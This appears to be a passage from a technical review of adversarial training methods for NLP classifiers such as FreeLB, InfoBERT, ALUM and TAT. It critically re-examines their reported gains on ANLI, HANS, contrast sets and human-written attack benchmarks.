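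SMART lost almost nothing when the other three datasets were removed from training, whereas the standard model lost about 3 points. SMART's gain was therefore larger with less training data, which fits the view that it acts as a regulariser. But the comparison again depends on a baseline copied from Nie and colleagues, who trained that model to check the quality of the ANLI training data and may not have tuned it carefully.

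### FreeLB and InfoBERT

Wang and colleagues ran FreeLB and InfoBERT themselves and took the SMART and ALUM scores from the original papers. They don't say where their test scores for standard RoBERTa came from, but they almost certainly copied them from Nie and colleagues. All four numbers match to the decimal, including a total of 53.7 that doesn't follow from the scores for the individual rounds.

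Their table therefore also overstates the gains. FreeLB's test score of 56.2 is 2.5 points above the baseline in the table, but only 1.2 above the recalculated baseline and 0.7 above the rerun model, which is within one standard error. InfoBERT scored 57.3 without FreeLB and 58.3 with it, gains of 2.3 and 3.3 points over the recalculated baseline.

The development set offers a fairer comparison because Wang and colleagues appear to have produced the standard RoBERTa scores themselves, as these differ from the development scores in the repository. Overall, standard fine-tuning scored 55.5 and FreeLB scored 55.3. FreeLB gained 1.1 points on round 1 and 1.4 on round 3 but lost 3.4 on round 2. These results suggest that FreeLB alone does little or nothing for RoBERTa on ANLI when the training data include ANLI.

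InfoBERT does better on the same development set, scoring 56.9 without FreeLB and 58.3 with it. FreeLB therefore adds 1.4 points to InfoBERT on the development set, where it added nothing to standard fine-tuning, and 1.0 on the test set. The pattern was reversed on Adversarial SQuAD, where FreeLB helped on its own but did not help InfoBERT. Differences this small can reverse by chance. Most of InfoBERT's gain on the test set doesn't need perturbed training inputs.

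The gains for BERT-large are similar but smaller. Standard fine-tuning scored 49.3 on the test set, again matching the ANLI paper. FreeLB and InfoBERT without FreeLB both scored 50.2, and the combination scored 51.2. The same part of the table lists 50.1 for ALUM, but that score isn't directly comparable with FreeLB's because it comes from Liu and colleagues' BERT-base, a model about a third the size of BERT-large.

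### Comparisons with a rerun baseline

ALUM's results with BERT-base are the best evidence that the perturbations themselves help on ANLI, because Liu and colleagues trained every model in the comparison. BERT+ is again the equal-time control. The table shows test accuracy.

| BERT-base model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 55.1 | 45.0 | 43.1 | 47.4 |
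| BERT+ | 57.7 | 43.7 | 43.0 | 47.8 |
| ALUM | 61.3 | 45.9 | 44.3 | 50.1 |

On the test set, ALUM is 2.3 points ahead of BERT+, or 1.9 standard errors by the unpaired method. Extra training time accounts for only 0.4 points of ALUM's lead over standard BERT. On the development set, ALUM leads BERT+ by 3.7 points, but Liu and colleagues used that set to choose the best version of each model, so the test result is more trustworthy.

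ALUM removed about 4% of the errors on ANLI and about 5% on MNLI's matched set, where it raised accuracy from BERT+'s 85.0% to 85.8%. The proportions were also similar for ordinary and adversarial SQuAD. The 2.3-point gain on ANLI therefore does not in itself show that ALUM helps more with human-written adversarial examples than with ordinary ones.

Wu and colleagues later reran their baselines as well. They argue that the usual perturbations mostly disrupt a model's output layer and have little effect on the encoder, the layers beneath it. Their method, CreAT, therefore looks for a perturbation that both raises the loss and changes the encoder's output vectors. They continued pretraining with it for 100,000 steps on nearly 100 gigabytes of web text, then fine-tuned in the standard way on ANLI and MNLI.

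CreAT raised BERT-base from 47.4 to 49.7, averaged over five runs. It raised DeBERTa-large, a stronger pretrained model, from 68.1 to 69.3. These averages count the three rounds equally, but the gains are still 2.3 and 1.2 points when the rounds are weighted by test size. The gain for DeBERTa is about one standard error by the unpaired method.

Wu and colleagues reran the baseline for their ANLI results but didn't control for the extra pretraining. They did include that control when testing BERT-base on AdvGLUE, a collection of adversarially altered GLUE items, where the extra pretraining accounted for 1.0 of CreAT's 3.7-point gain over the original model. If the share on ANLI were similar, the perturbations would account for roughly 1.7 points of BERT-base's gain there. The paper's table also lists ALUM and InfoBERT, but their scores are copied and come from RoBERTa models trained on more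 NLI data, so the table doesn't show how CreAT compares with either method.

BERT-base gained most on round 1, by 3.6 points with ALUM and 4.1 with CreAT, whereas RoBERTa gained most on round 3 with every method in its table. Annotators wrote the round 1 items to fool BERT and the round 3 items to fool RoBERTa, so each model improved most on items written to fool that type of model.

The gain could mean that the training repairs weaknesses the writers had found, or it could come from how the test items were chosen. Every test item in round 1 is there because a particular BERT model got it wrong, so almost any change that makes a new BERT less like that one may help it get some of the items right. Training with random perturbations might do so too, but none of these papers tried it on ANLI, so their results can't distinguish the two explanations.

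## Human-written attacks the model was not trained on

The ANLI gains reported for ALUM and SMART came from models trained on ANLI's own training data, but people who deploy a model rarely have examples of the attacks it will face. Wang and colleagues also tested this harder case by fine-tuning models on SNLI and MNLI alone and then evaluating them on ANLI. The table compares their accuracies with those of Nie and colleagues, who fine-tuned the same two models on the same two datasets.

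| Model | Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | standard, Nie and colleagues | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 31.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | standard, Wang and colleagues | 49.2 | 27.6 | 24.8 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | FreeLB | 48.1 | 30.4 | 26.3 | 34.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | InfoBERT without FreeLB | 47.3 | 31.2 | 31.1 | 36.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | InfoBERT with FreeLB | 50.0 | 30.6 | 29.3 | 36.2 |
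| BERT-large | standard, Nie and colleagues | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 19.8 |
| BERT-large | standard, Wang and colleagues | 21.8 | 28.3 | 28.8 | 26.5 |
| BERT-large | FreeLB | 22.2 | 28.5 | 30.8 | 27.4 |
| BERT-large | InfoBERT without FreeLB | 26.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 | 28.7 |
| BERT-large | InfoBERT with FreeLB | 25.9 | 28.1 | 30.3 | 28.2 |

FreeLB raised RoBERTa from 33.2% to 34.4% and BERT from 26.5% to 27.4%. The three labels are equally common in the test, so guessing would score 33.3%. By the unpaired method, both gains are about one standard error or less. The same models gained 1.4 and 1.7 points on the development set, so there may be a small real effect. But the two RoBERTa models with no defence differ by 2.1 points, more than FreeLB added.

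InfoBERT without FreeLB raised scores more, by 3.0 points for RoBERTa and 2.2 for BERT, although it never trains on perturbed embeddings. Adding FreeLB did not improve RoBERTa's score further and lowered BERT's by half a point.

All the RoBERTa models score below the 33% expected from random guessing on rounds 2 and 3, so they must be making systematic mistakes that the writers had found. A higher score therefore need not mean better inference. If standard RoBERTa had guessed at random on 18% of the round 3 items, its expected score would have risen by 1.5 points, the same gain that FreeLB made there. FreeLB probably did not work by adding random guesses, since its accuracy on ordinary SNLI items rose from 92.6% to 93.4%. Still, a model can climb from 25% towards 33% by losing some of the biases that the writers exploited, without getting better at the task.

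### Items chosen by one model's mistakes

Nie and colleagues kept only round 1 items that their BERT-large had got wrong, so it scored 0.0% on that round. Wang and colleagues' BERT-large, fine-tuned on the same data with no defence, scored 21.8% on the same round. The two models scored almost the same on rounds 2 and 3, where the writers were attacking RoBERTa.

Using the original BERT as a baseline would therefore greatly overstate how much a defence helps. FreeLB scores 27.4% overall, 7.6 points above the original model's 19.8%, but retraining alone accounts for 6.7 of those points.

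The effect arises because runs with different random seeds get different items wrong. Let p be the probability that a fresh run gets a particular item wrong. If researchers build a test from one run's mistakes, an item's chance of inclusion is proportional to p, and the expected error rate of a second run on that test is

E[p²] / E[p]

where E is the average over all the items that people wrote. This equals 1 only if every run makes the same mistakes. For BERT on round 1 it would be about 0.78, assuming that the two teams used much the same fine-tuning recipe. The formula also treats the items as fixed in advance, whereas ANLI writers revised failed attempts, which probably tied the items more closely to that one model.

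Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, found a similar effect with questions about images. Crowdworkers wrote questions to fool a leading system, which then scored 10.3% on the resulting test. The same system trained with a different random seed scored 26.6%, about as well as quite different models. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the writers had partly adapted to one copy of the system. They say the gap may also have arisen because they used the new test's validation set to pick the best version of every model except the one the writers had attacked.

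A retrained baseline controls for the advantage of being a different copy of the target model, but not for the advantage of being a different kind of model, which a change in training may also bring. InfoBERT's results are consistent with such an advantage, since BERT and RoBERTa each gained most on the rounds written against their own kind of model. Without FreeLB, InfoBERT raised BERT's score by 4.6 points on round 1, which was written against a BERT model, and by 1.4 and 1.0 points on the later rounds. It lowered RoBERTa's score by 1.9 points on round 1 but raised it by 3.6 and 6.3 points on the later rounds, which were written against RoBERTa.

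### Word swaps and newly written sentences

FreeLB appears to help much more against TextFooler, a program that swaps in synonyms, than against human-written attacks, where the gain is about one point. On SNLI items that TextFooler had altered to fool RoBERTa, FreeLB raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 19.4% to 41.2%, and on altered MNLI items from 24.9% to about 50%. The training data were again only SNLI and MNLI.

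Much of that contrast arises because TextFooler chose the swaps to fool the baseline, standard RoBERTa. With swaps chosen against the other model, FreeLB gained only 4 to 6 points on SNLI. On MNLI, the gains were 2.2 to 3.5 points for RoBERTa and 5.4 to 7.0 for BERT. These gains still exceed those on ANLI, but by a few points instead of twenty.

It is reasonable to expect some difference because TextFooler starts from a sentence that the model classifies correctly and looks for word swaps that change the model's answer, so a defence only has to preserve the correct answer. Greater smoothness could help with that, even though a single swap moves the input well outside the region used in training.

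An ANLI writer can start from a sentence the model doesn't interpret correctly. In one example from round 2, the premise defines melee weapons as those used in hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons, and the hypothesis is that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat. The premise contradicts the hypothesis, but the target model answered "entailment". Making the model's answer more stable around this input would only reinforce the error. To answer correctly, the model has to account for the contrast in the premise.

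The freedom to write new text seems to matter more than whether a person wrote it. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) limited people to swapping words in film reviews. They fooled a sentiment classifier about as well as the algorithms did, and much more efficiently, but they were worse at preserving the original sentiment.

People are far better at fooling models when they can write freely. In *Adversarial VQA* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2021), crowdworkers asked their own questions about images, and 38% of the questions produced confirmed errors, with an average of 1.6 tries per image. TextFooler, which altered existing questions, succeeded on 1.4% and needed 39.5 tries on average. The comparison is loose because new questions can be harder as well as differently worded, but being able to ask harder questions is also an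 advantage human attackers have.

### Human attacks on other tasks

Researchers have also tested embedding-space training itself on questions about images. *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* (2020) introduced VILLA, which adds this training to an image-and-text model called UNITER. On VQA v2, the standard collection of questions about images, VILLA raised the smaller UNITER model's score from 72.7 to 73.6. Two teams later compared VILLA with UNITER on questions people wrote to fool such models.

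| Comparison | VQA v2, UNITER | VQA v2, VILLA | Human attacks, UNITER | Human attacks, VILLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues, base models | 71.9 | 70.9 | 25.2 | 25.1 |
| Sheng and colleagues, large models | 73.6 | 72.3 | 26.9 | 25.8 |
| Li and colleagues, base models | 72.7 | 73.4 | 18.8 | 19.7 |
| Li and colleagues, base models trained on human attacks | 72.7 | 74.3 | 24.1 | 26.1 |

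Sheng and colleagues conclude that VILLA may be more robust to attacks by programs but less robust to attacks by people. Their evidence is weak, because their VILLA models also did worse than UNITER on ordinary questions, the opposite of the original result. Their VILLA models may simply have been poorly tuned.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, VILLA gained 0.9 points on the human attacks and 0.7 on ordinary questions. When the training data included human attacks, the gains were 2.0 and 1.6 points. The training helped about as much on ordinary questions as on adversarial ones.

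Even the 0.9-point difference may come from how the test questions were chosen. The crowdworkers attacked three models, including UNITER-base but not VILLA. BUTD, an older model that they didn't attack either, also scored 19.7, although it was almost six points worse than VILLA on ordinary questions. Li and colleagues think perturbations help so little because they hardly change the content of the training data, such as the kinds of question and the objects in the images. The human-written attacks were hard because they required counting, reading text in the image and reasoning.

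In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a newer language model, DeBERTa-v3-large, to detect passages that describe someone being injured. They did this in three ways: with worst-case perturbations of the embeddings, with worst-case perturbations of a hidden layer, and with random noise in that layer. None of the three used attacks written in text. They tested the resulting models on human-written attacks from *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), a project that had attacked a classifier for the same task and retrained it on the results.

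Casper and colleagues measured how well each method combined ordinary accuracy with accuracy on the attacks. By this measure, perturbing the hidden layer improved the model 1.1% more than perturbing the embeddings. It did best where the two kinds of accuracy were most evenly balanced, but elsewhere it didn't always beat embedding perturbations or noise. The comparison with noise is the closest thing to a random-noise control on human-written attacks, but it is inexact because they added the noise to a hidden layer rather than the embeddings. They also plot the results without giving a summary figure for noise against embedding perturbations.

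### Adding human attacks to the training data

Training on human-written attacks raises ANLI scores far more than FreeLB does. The table shows how RoBERTa-large's accuracy changed as Nie and colleagues added training datasets. The last total is the recalculated one.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 31.1 |
| FEVER added | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 32.8 |
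| Round 1 added | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 35.8 |
| Round 2 added | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 43.7 |
| Round 3 added | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 55.0 |

The total rises by more than 22 points, compared with 1.2 for FreeLB. The extra volume of data doesn't explain this gain. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues replaced part of SNLI and MNLI with ANLI items while keeping the training set the same size, and RoBERTa's accuracy on the development set rose from 26.1% to 42.9% on round 2 and from 27.1% to 42.0% on round 3.

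However, most of the improvement on each round came only when that round's own training data was added. Accuracy on round 3 stayed between 20% and 22% until round 3 data was included. Two scores in the table, 19.3% on round 2 and 20.4% on round 3, are especially low because people wrote those rounds' attacks against models with exactly the same training as the models scored.

BERT's results show the effect on unseen rounds more clearly because BERT was not a target after round 1. Adding the round 1 data raised its accuracy on round 2 from 28.9% to 32.6%, and adding rounds 1 and 2 raised its accuracy on round 3 from 28.8% to 33.4%. These gains of 3.7 and 4.6 points are the right ones to compare with FreeLB's gains for BERT on the same rounds, which were 0.2 and 2.0 points. Training on human-written attacks therefore helped more than FreeLB, by 3.5 and 2.6 points, but it brought BERT only to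 about chance. Adding each round's own data to the training set then raised accuracy on that round by almost 13 points.

Some of those larger gains may not reflect robustness either. When Nie and colleagues switched from training on SNLI and MNLI to the full training mixture, the accuracy of a RoBERTa that saw only the hypotheses rose from 29.4% to 46.3% on round 2 and from 32.2% to 42.8% on round 3. Much of what the model learned from the later rounds could therefore be how their writers phrased each kind of hypothesis.

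### Training on imitations of human attacks

Collecting human attacks is expensive, so Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, tried to generate more. They took BERT-large trained on SNLI, MNLI and the real round 1 attacks, trained it further on generated attacks, and tested it on all three rounds, using rounds 2 and 3 to represent future attackers.

They generated the attacks with T5, which did about as well as BERT-large on NLI, so that any improvement would not come from a more capable model. In the first method, direct imitation, T5 learned to produce a round 1 hypothesis from its premise and label. The second method, ICE, adds a small classifier that checks the unfinished hypothesis after each word piece and adjusts T5's internal state towards the intended label. ICE tends to recombine phrases. For example, it combined a hypothesis about the population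 of Nassau County with one about the Crystal Mountain resort to produce "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016."

For comparison, Sinha and colleagues altered the round 1 attacks with TextFooler and with BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to suggest replacement words. They also tried CT-GAN, a text generator that uses random variation, and applied their own two methods to SNLI and MNLI instead of to human attacks. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

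| Added to the training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| TextFooler | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| CT-GAN | 26.8 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| Direct imitation of SNLI and MNLI | 22.9 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| ICE on SNLI and MNLI | 33.9 | 33.7 | 33.5 |
| Direct imitation of round 1 | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| ICE on round 1 | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

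Imitating human attacks raised accuracy from 44.1% to 50.1% on round 1 and from 32.5% to 43.4% on round 2, both with ICE, and from 29.4% to 40.2% on round 3 with direct imitation. All three baseline scores are within 0.1 points of those Nie and colleagues got from BERT with the same training data, so the baseline is sound. Longer training on the real attacks did not produce the same gains.

Training on word swaps made the model worse on rounds 1 and 2 and brought it one or two points closer to chance on round 3. Sinha and colleagues conclude that synthetic attacks with small changes don't prepare a model for human attackers. Their experiment supports this for word swaps, but they did not test embedding perturbations. They classify FreeLB separately, as a change to the training method that developers could combine with generated data.

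Wrong labels are only part of the problem with word swaps. Sinha and colleagues checked 100 generated items from each of three methods and found that the label was correct for 51% of TextFooler's, 78% of ICE's and 39% of direct imitation's, yet direct imitation helped on every round. An attack's success rate was also a poor guide to whether training on it would help. TextFooler's correctly labelled items fooled the model 98% of the time, more often than those from either kind of imitation.

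In Nie and colleagues' experiments, BERT trained on the real data from rounds 1 and 2 scored 33.4% on round 3, well below the 40.2% from imitating round 1 alone. It isn't obvious why the imitations would help more than the real attacks. The imitations may have taught the model wording habits that ANLI's writers share. Training on the generated hypotheses without their premises could help to test this.

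The method also needs many real attacks to imitate. With 500, accuracy on round 2 was 30.8%, slightly below the baseline. With 1,024, it was 36.5%, although the classifier itself had already trained on all 16,946 round 1 items. The generated data also lowered accuracy on SNLI and MNLI.

Sinha and colleagues repeated the experiment on hate speech, using posts that people had again written to fool a series of classifiers. They measured the probability that the model ranks a hateful post above a harmless one. Direct imitation raised this probability from 0.76 to 0.84 on the round it imitated but did not help on later rounds. ICE raised it from 0.78 to 0.80 and from 0.77 to 0.79 on the two later rounds, but these gains were about the size of the standard errors.

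### Fixed tests and live attackers

All these accuracy figures come from fixed sets of attacks that people wrote against an earlier model. They measure how many old attacks still work, whereas a live attacker can look for weaknesses in the new model, including any that the defence created. The difference can be large. Altinisik and colleagues found that embedding-trained models lost most of their protection when programs attacked them directly.

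Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) presented a platform for live testing, based on the argument that how easily people fool a model is a better measure of its quality than a fixed test. ANLI was collected in this way, with people trying to fool a newly trained model in each round. The clearest comparison is between rounds 2 and 3 on Wikipedia premises, because both used RoBERTa and the main change in training was the addition of the round 2 attacks. The share of hypotheses that were confirmed model errors fell from 8.1% to 6.9%, and the average number of tries per error rose from 6.4 to 7.4. Training on human attacks apparently made the model slightly harder to fool, but by far less than the rise from 20% to 44% on the fixed round 3 test would suggest.

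With images, the same approach failed at first. After Li and colleagues retrained their models on the first round of attacks, the rate of confirmed errors rose from 35% to 49%. They suspect that the crowdworkers learned the models' weaknesses faster than retraining fixed them. The rate fell to 34% in the third round, but that round also introduced new kinds of images.

These live tests all measured the effect of training models on human-written attacks. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they collected no new attacks on their improved models, and nobody in the VILLA comparisons attacked VILLA directly. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have had people attack the same model with and without embedding-space adversarial training.

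Such a study would be feasible. Researchers could randomly assign writers to one of the two models, without telling them which, and compare the rates of confirmed errors. At ANLI's round 2 error rate of 8%, 10,000 hypotheses per model would give the difference a standard error of about 0.4 points, or somewhat more because some writers are better at fooling models than others. That would be enough to detect a difference of about one point. The total of 20,000 hypotheses is less than half of the roughly 47,000 that Nie and colleagues collected in round 2 alone.

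## HANS and contrast sets

HANS and contrast sets test for particular faults. A model does badly on HANS if it infers entailment from shared words, and on a contrast set if it keeps its answer after an edit that changes the correct answer. Higher scores on these tests could therefore show that a training method has removed a specific shortcut. An overall ANLI score cannot show this, because someone attacking a model can use any weakness it has.

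Pereira and colleagues ran the main experiment on HANS. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI in four ways, then tested each model on HANS and three other NLI datasets without further training. One of these, MedNLI, comes from patients' medical records. The table gives accuracy, with MNLI's matched development set for comparison.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | SNLI | SciTail | MedNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
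| Standard | 84.5 | 55.4 | 80.1 | 77.3 | 43.2 |
| FreeLB | 85.4 | 62.0 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 56.8 |
| VAT | 85.5 | 62.5 | 80.8 | 78.5 | 58.1 |
| TAT | 86.2 | 65.8 | 81.0 | 78.8 | 60.6 |

The methods gain 0.9 to 1.7 points on MNLI and 6.6 to 10.4 points on HANS. They also remove a larger share of the standard model's errors on HANS. TAT removes 23% of the errors on HANS, compared with 11% on MNLI, 7% on SciTail and 5% on SNLI. FreeLB and VAT remove about 15% on HANS and 6% on MNLI. ALUM, by contrast, removed about the same share of errors on ordinary and adversarial tests. The HANS results are therefore the best evidence that embedding-space adversarial training does more than raise general accuracy.

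The gains on MedNLI are even larger, at 13.6 to 17.4 points. But all three methods beat the standard model by similar amounts, so an unusually poor run of that model could explain much of the difference.

Pereira and colleagues also fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual model, on English data and tested it in 15 languages. TAT averaged 81.7%, against 80.9% for standard fine-tuning. R3F, which uses random noise, averaged 81.2%, and a close variant averaged 81.4%. On this test, perturbing in the worst-case direction scored at most half a point higher than adding random noise.

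### What a HANS score means

Chance accuracy on HANS is 50%, even though the models choose among three labels. Half of the items are entailments, and McCoy and colleagues count both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. A model that guesses evenly among the labels therefore gets a third of the entailments and two thirds of the other items right, which averages to 50%.

A standard BERT labels nearly all the entailments correctly. If the models in the table did too, the standard one got about 11% of the non-entailments right and TAT, the best of the four, got about 32%. TAT would then still follow the shortcut on about two-thirds of the non-entailments.

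However, Pereira and colleagues give only overall accuracy, which can be the same for models that behave very differently. Rajič, Stresec and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics*. They trained BERT-base on MNLI with focal loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct label. The larger γ is, the less the model learns from examples it already gets right with confidence. The table averages their results over the three heuristics.

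| Loss | Entailment items | Non-entailment items | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (γ = 0) | 99.6 | 4.8 | 52.2 |
| Focal, γ = 5 | 92.0 | 27.1 | 59.5 |
| Focal, γ = 10 | 19.8 | 92.7 | 56.2 |

With γ at 10, the model beats ordinary training by four points because it hardly ever answers "entailment", whereas the ordinarily trained model gives that answer indiscriminately. Nothing suggests that FreeLB, VAT or TAT had such an extreme effect, since they raised accuracy on MNLI and SNLI. A milder shift away from "entailment" could still explain part of their gain on HANS, but checking this would require scores for each label.

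### Variation between runs

Scores on HANS also vary widely by chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on the HANS non-entailments that target the lexical overlap heuristic ranged from 5% to 55%. On items where the hypothesis swaps the premise's subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%.

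| HANS items | Lowest | Mean | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, lexical overlap | 93 | 96 | 98 | 1 |
| Entailment, subsequence | 98 | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| Entailment, constituent | 96 | 99 | 100 | 1 |
| Non-entailment, lexical overlap | 5 | 28 | 55 | 12 |
| Non-entailment, subsequence | 1 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| Non-entailment, constituent | 3 | 13 | 24 | 4 |

The six groups are the same size, so the mean overall score was about 56.7%, close to the 55.4% that Pereira and colleagues report for standard training. A change of one standard deviation (12 points) in one group moves the overall score by 2 points. If the three non-entailment groups rise and fall together, the overall standard deviation is about 3 points.

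If the adversarial methods vary as much as standard training does, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of one run, or roughly 3 to 4 points. FreeLB's gain of 6.6 points is 1.6 to 2.3 of these standard deviations, VAT's is 1.7 to 2.5 and TAT's is 2.5 to 3.7. Chance could therefore plausibly explain the gains from FreeLB and VAT, but TAT's less easily. A standard run that matched the highest of the 100 results in every group at once would score only 65.2%, just below TAT.

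It may seem odd that a test with 30,000 items is so unstable. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, traced the problem to the templates. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a run gets item i right and 0 if it gets it wrong. The variance of the accuracy over N items is then

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

where the second sum covers every pair of items. The first term is the variance the test would have if runs got different items wrong independently. The second is large when a run tends to get many similar items right or wrong together, as happens when they come from one template.

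If BERT-base's results on different HANS items varied independently between runs, its score would have a standard deviation of 0.10 points, but the actual figure was 1.51. For MNLI's matched set, the corresponding figures were 0.18 and 0.24. HANS scores therefore vary as much between runs as they would on a test of about 130 independent items. The usual formula for sampling error treats items as independent, so it can't be used to compare runs on HANS.

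The runs may also fall into distinct groups instead of varying smoothly. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later research on the same 100 BERT models, which found that models that did well on lexical overlap and models that did badly lie in separate basins of the loss, meaning that the loss rises between one group's weights and the other's. Adversarial training might change how often a run ends up in the better basin, but testing this would take many runs of each method.

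### Differences in the training recipe

The HANS score also varies with ordinary fine-tuning choices, not just with the seed, and these choices can change it by more than any adversarial method did. The table compares BERT-base models that four teams trained on MNLI without perturbation.

| Standard BERT-base | Runs | MNLI | HANS | Standard deviation on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajič and colleagues, early stopping | 5 | 83.8 | 52.2 | 1.0 |
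| Pereira and colleagues | one score | 84.5 | 55.4 | – |
| McCoy, Min and Linzen | 100 | about 84 | 56.7 | about 2 to 3 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 10 | 85.1 | 61.6 | 1.6 |
| Rajič and colleagues, no early stopping | 5 | 84.1 | 64.8 | 1.0 |

Early stopping keeps the version of the model with the lowest loss on held-out data. When Rajič and colleagues trained without it, apparently for the full ten epochs, HANS accuracy rose by 12.6 points and MNLI accuracy by only 0.3. The resulting HANS accuracy is within about a point of TAT's 65.8%.

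This weakens the apparent support for adversarial training in Pereira and colleagues' results. Longer ordinary training can also raise scores on HANS far more than on MNLI. Pereira and colleagues allowed up to six epochs and chose between two learning rates, but they don't say which settings each model ended up with. If they kept the version that did best on MNLI, and adversarial training delays overfitting, they may have chosen a later version of the adversarially trained model. Its HANS score could then have risen simply because it trained longer.

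Pereira and colleagues' MNLI and HANS scores for standard training may not come from the same model. Their standard-training scores are identical to those in Jiang and colleagues' comparison of the parts of SMART on all five tasks in that comparison. Pereira and colleagues may have copied those scores and trained another model to test on HANS.

All three methods beat standard training on HANS, and Cheng and colleagues found the same for three versions of VAT, which also beat random noise. This agreement makes luck a less likely explanation, though each team compared its adversarial models with a single standard score. With only one score per method, these results suggest that adversarial training helps but don't establish how much it helps or which method is best.

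Repeated runs with the same number of epochs, scored by label and heuristic, would be much more informative. The non-entailments that target the subsequence heuristic would be especially useful. None of the 100 standard runs got more than 14% of them right, so a method's score of 30% would be hard to explain by random seed alone.

### Invariance and sensitivity

Contrast sets raise a different problem. Because embedding-space adversarial training rewards steady predictions, it could make a model ignore small edits that matter.

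In one example from Chen, Ji and Evans, the premise is that employers are still driving, and the hypothesis is that employers have continued to operate motor vehicles. When they changed "employers" to "employee" in the hypothesis, BERT still predicted "entailment" with a probability of 99.5%, although the meaning had changed. When they instead replaced "continued" with the supposed synonym "incessant" and made "employers" singular in the premise, BERT's prediction changed to "neutral", although this was only a clumsy change of wording.

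Steadiness and sensitivity conflict when an edit that changes the right answer lies closer to the original than one that preserves it:

d(x, x_changed) < d(x, x_same)

Here d is the distance that the training method uses. If training makes the model's answer constant as far out as x_same, the model will also give that answer for x_changed and get that item wrong. Synonym-based training can easily cause this error, because words such as "employer" and "employee" occur in similar contexts and may have similar embeddings.

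The perturbation balls in SMART, ALUM and TAT almost certainly contain no other word's embedding, so they contain no edited sentence. A model's prediction could stay constant throughout the ball and still change between the ball's edge and the edited sentence. The prediction also need not be completely constant near the original.

Suppose a model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.1 for the edited version, and the edit moves one word's embedding by a distance of 1. If the probability falls evenly over that distance, it falls by about 0.0002 within ALUM's maximum distance of 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ for one word. The resulting penalty is less than a millionth, compared with an ordinary loss of 0.11. ALUM would therefore do almost nothing to reduce the model's response to the edit.

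FreeLB's larger ball makes the conflict more serious. If its entire MNLI limit of 0.2 were applied to that word, the same probability would fall from 0.9 to 0.74 and the loss would rise from 0.11 to 0.30. FreeLB would train the model to change its answer more slowly near the original, although the model could still change it farther away.

This calculation uses the direction of one real edit, whereas the training searches for the direction in which the prediction changes fastest. The prediction may change much faster in that direction than along the edit, and training the model to reduce that change might also affect how it responds to real edits. Keeping the perturbations small makes harm less likely but doesn't rule it out, so the question needs direct tests.

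### FreeLB on contrast sets

Direct evidence is scarce. *CLINE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) appears to be the only published test of FreeLB on contrast sets, and no such test of SMART, ALUM or TAT seems to exist. *CLINE* compares standard fine-tuning with FreeLB on IMDB film reviews and SNLI, using both contrast sets and items that TextFooler altered with synonym swaps.

| Model | Training | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, contrast set | SNLI, TextFooler | SNLI, contrast set |
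|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | standard | 88.7 | 89.8 | 48.6 | 73.0 |
| BERT-base | FreeLB | 91.9 | 87.7 | 56.1 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | standard | 93.9 | 93.0 | 55.1 | 75.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | FreeLB | 95.2 | 92.6 | 58.1 | 74.6 |

FreeLB improved accuracy on every set of synonym swaps, by 1.3 to 7.5 points, and lowered it on every contrast set, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. We would expect this pattern if FreeLB made the model too reluctant to change its predictions when the text changes. In one example, a reviewer remembers the early Muppets fondly but says the film is dizzying and not worth an adult's time. Standard BERT correctly classified the review as negative, while the FreeLB version classified it as positive. Wang, Ding and colleagues suggest that FreeLB treated the few negative phrases as noise. But they chose this example because only standard BERT got it right, and there are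 presumably others that only the FreeLB version got right.

The drops may come from how they chose the standard models. In a later experiment in the same paper, they fine-tuned each model with five learning rates and kept the one that scored best on the contrast set itself. The standard scores there are identical to those in the table above, so the standard models in the table were also the best of five. It is unclear whether they selected the FreeLB models the same way. If they did not, selection alone could explain much of the difference. The best of five random draws is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, so if scores have a standard deviation of about one point between runs, selection would raise the standard scores by about 1.2 points, which is also the average drop in the table.

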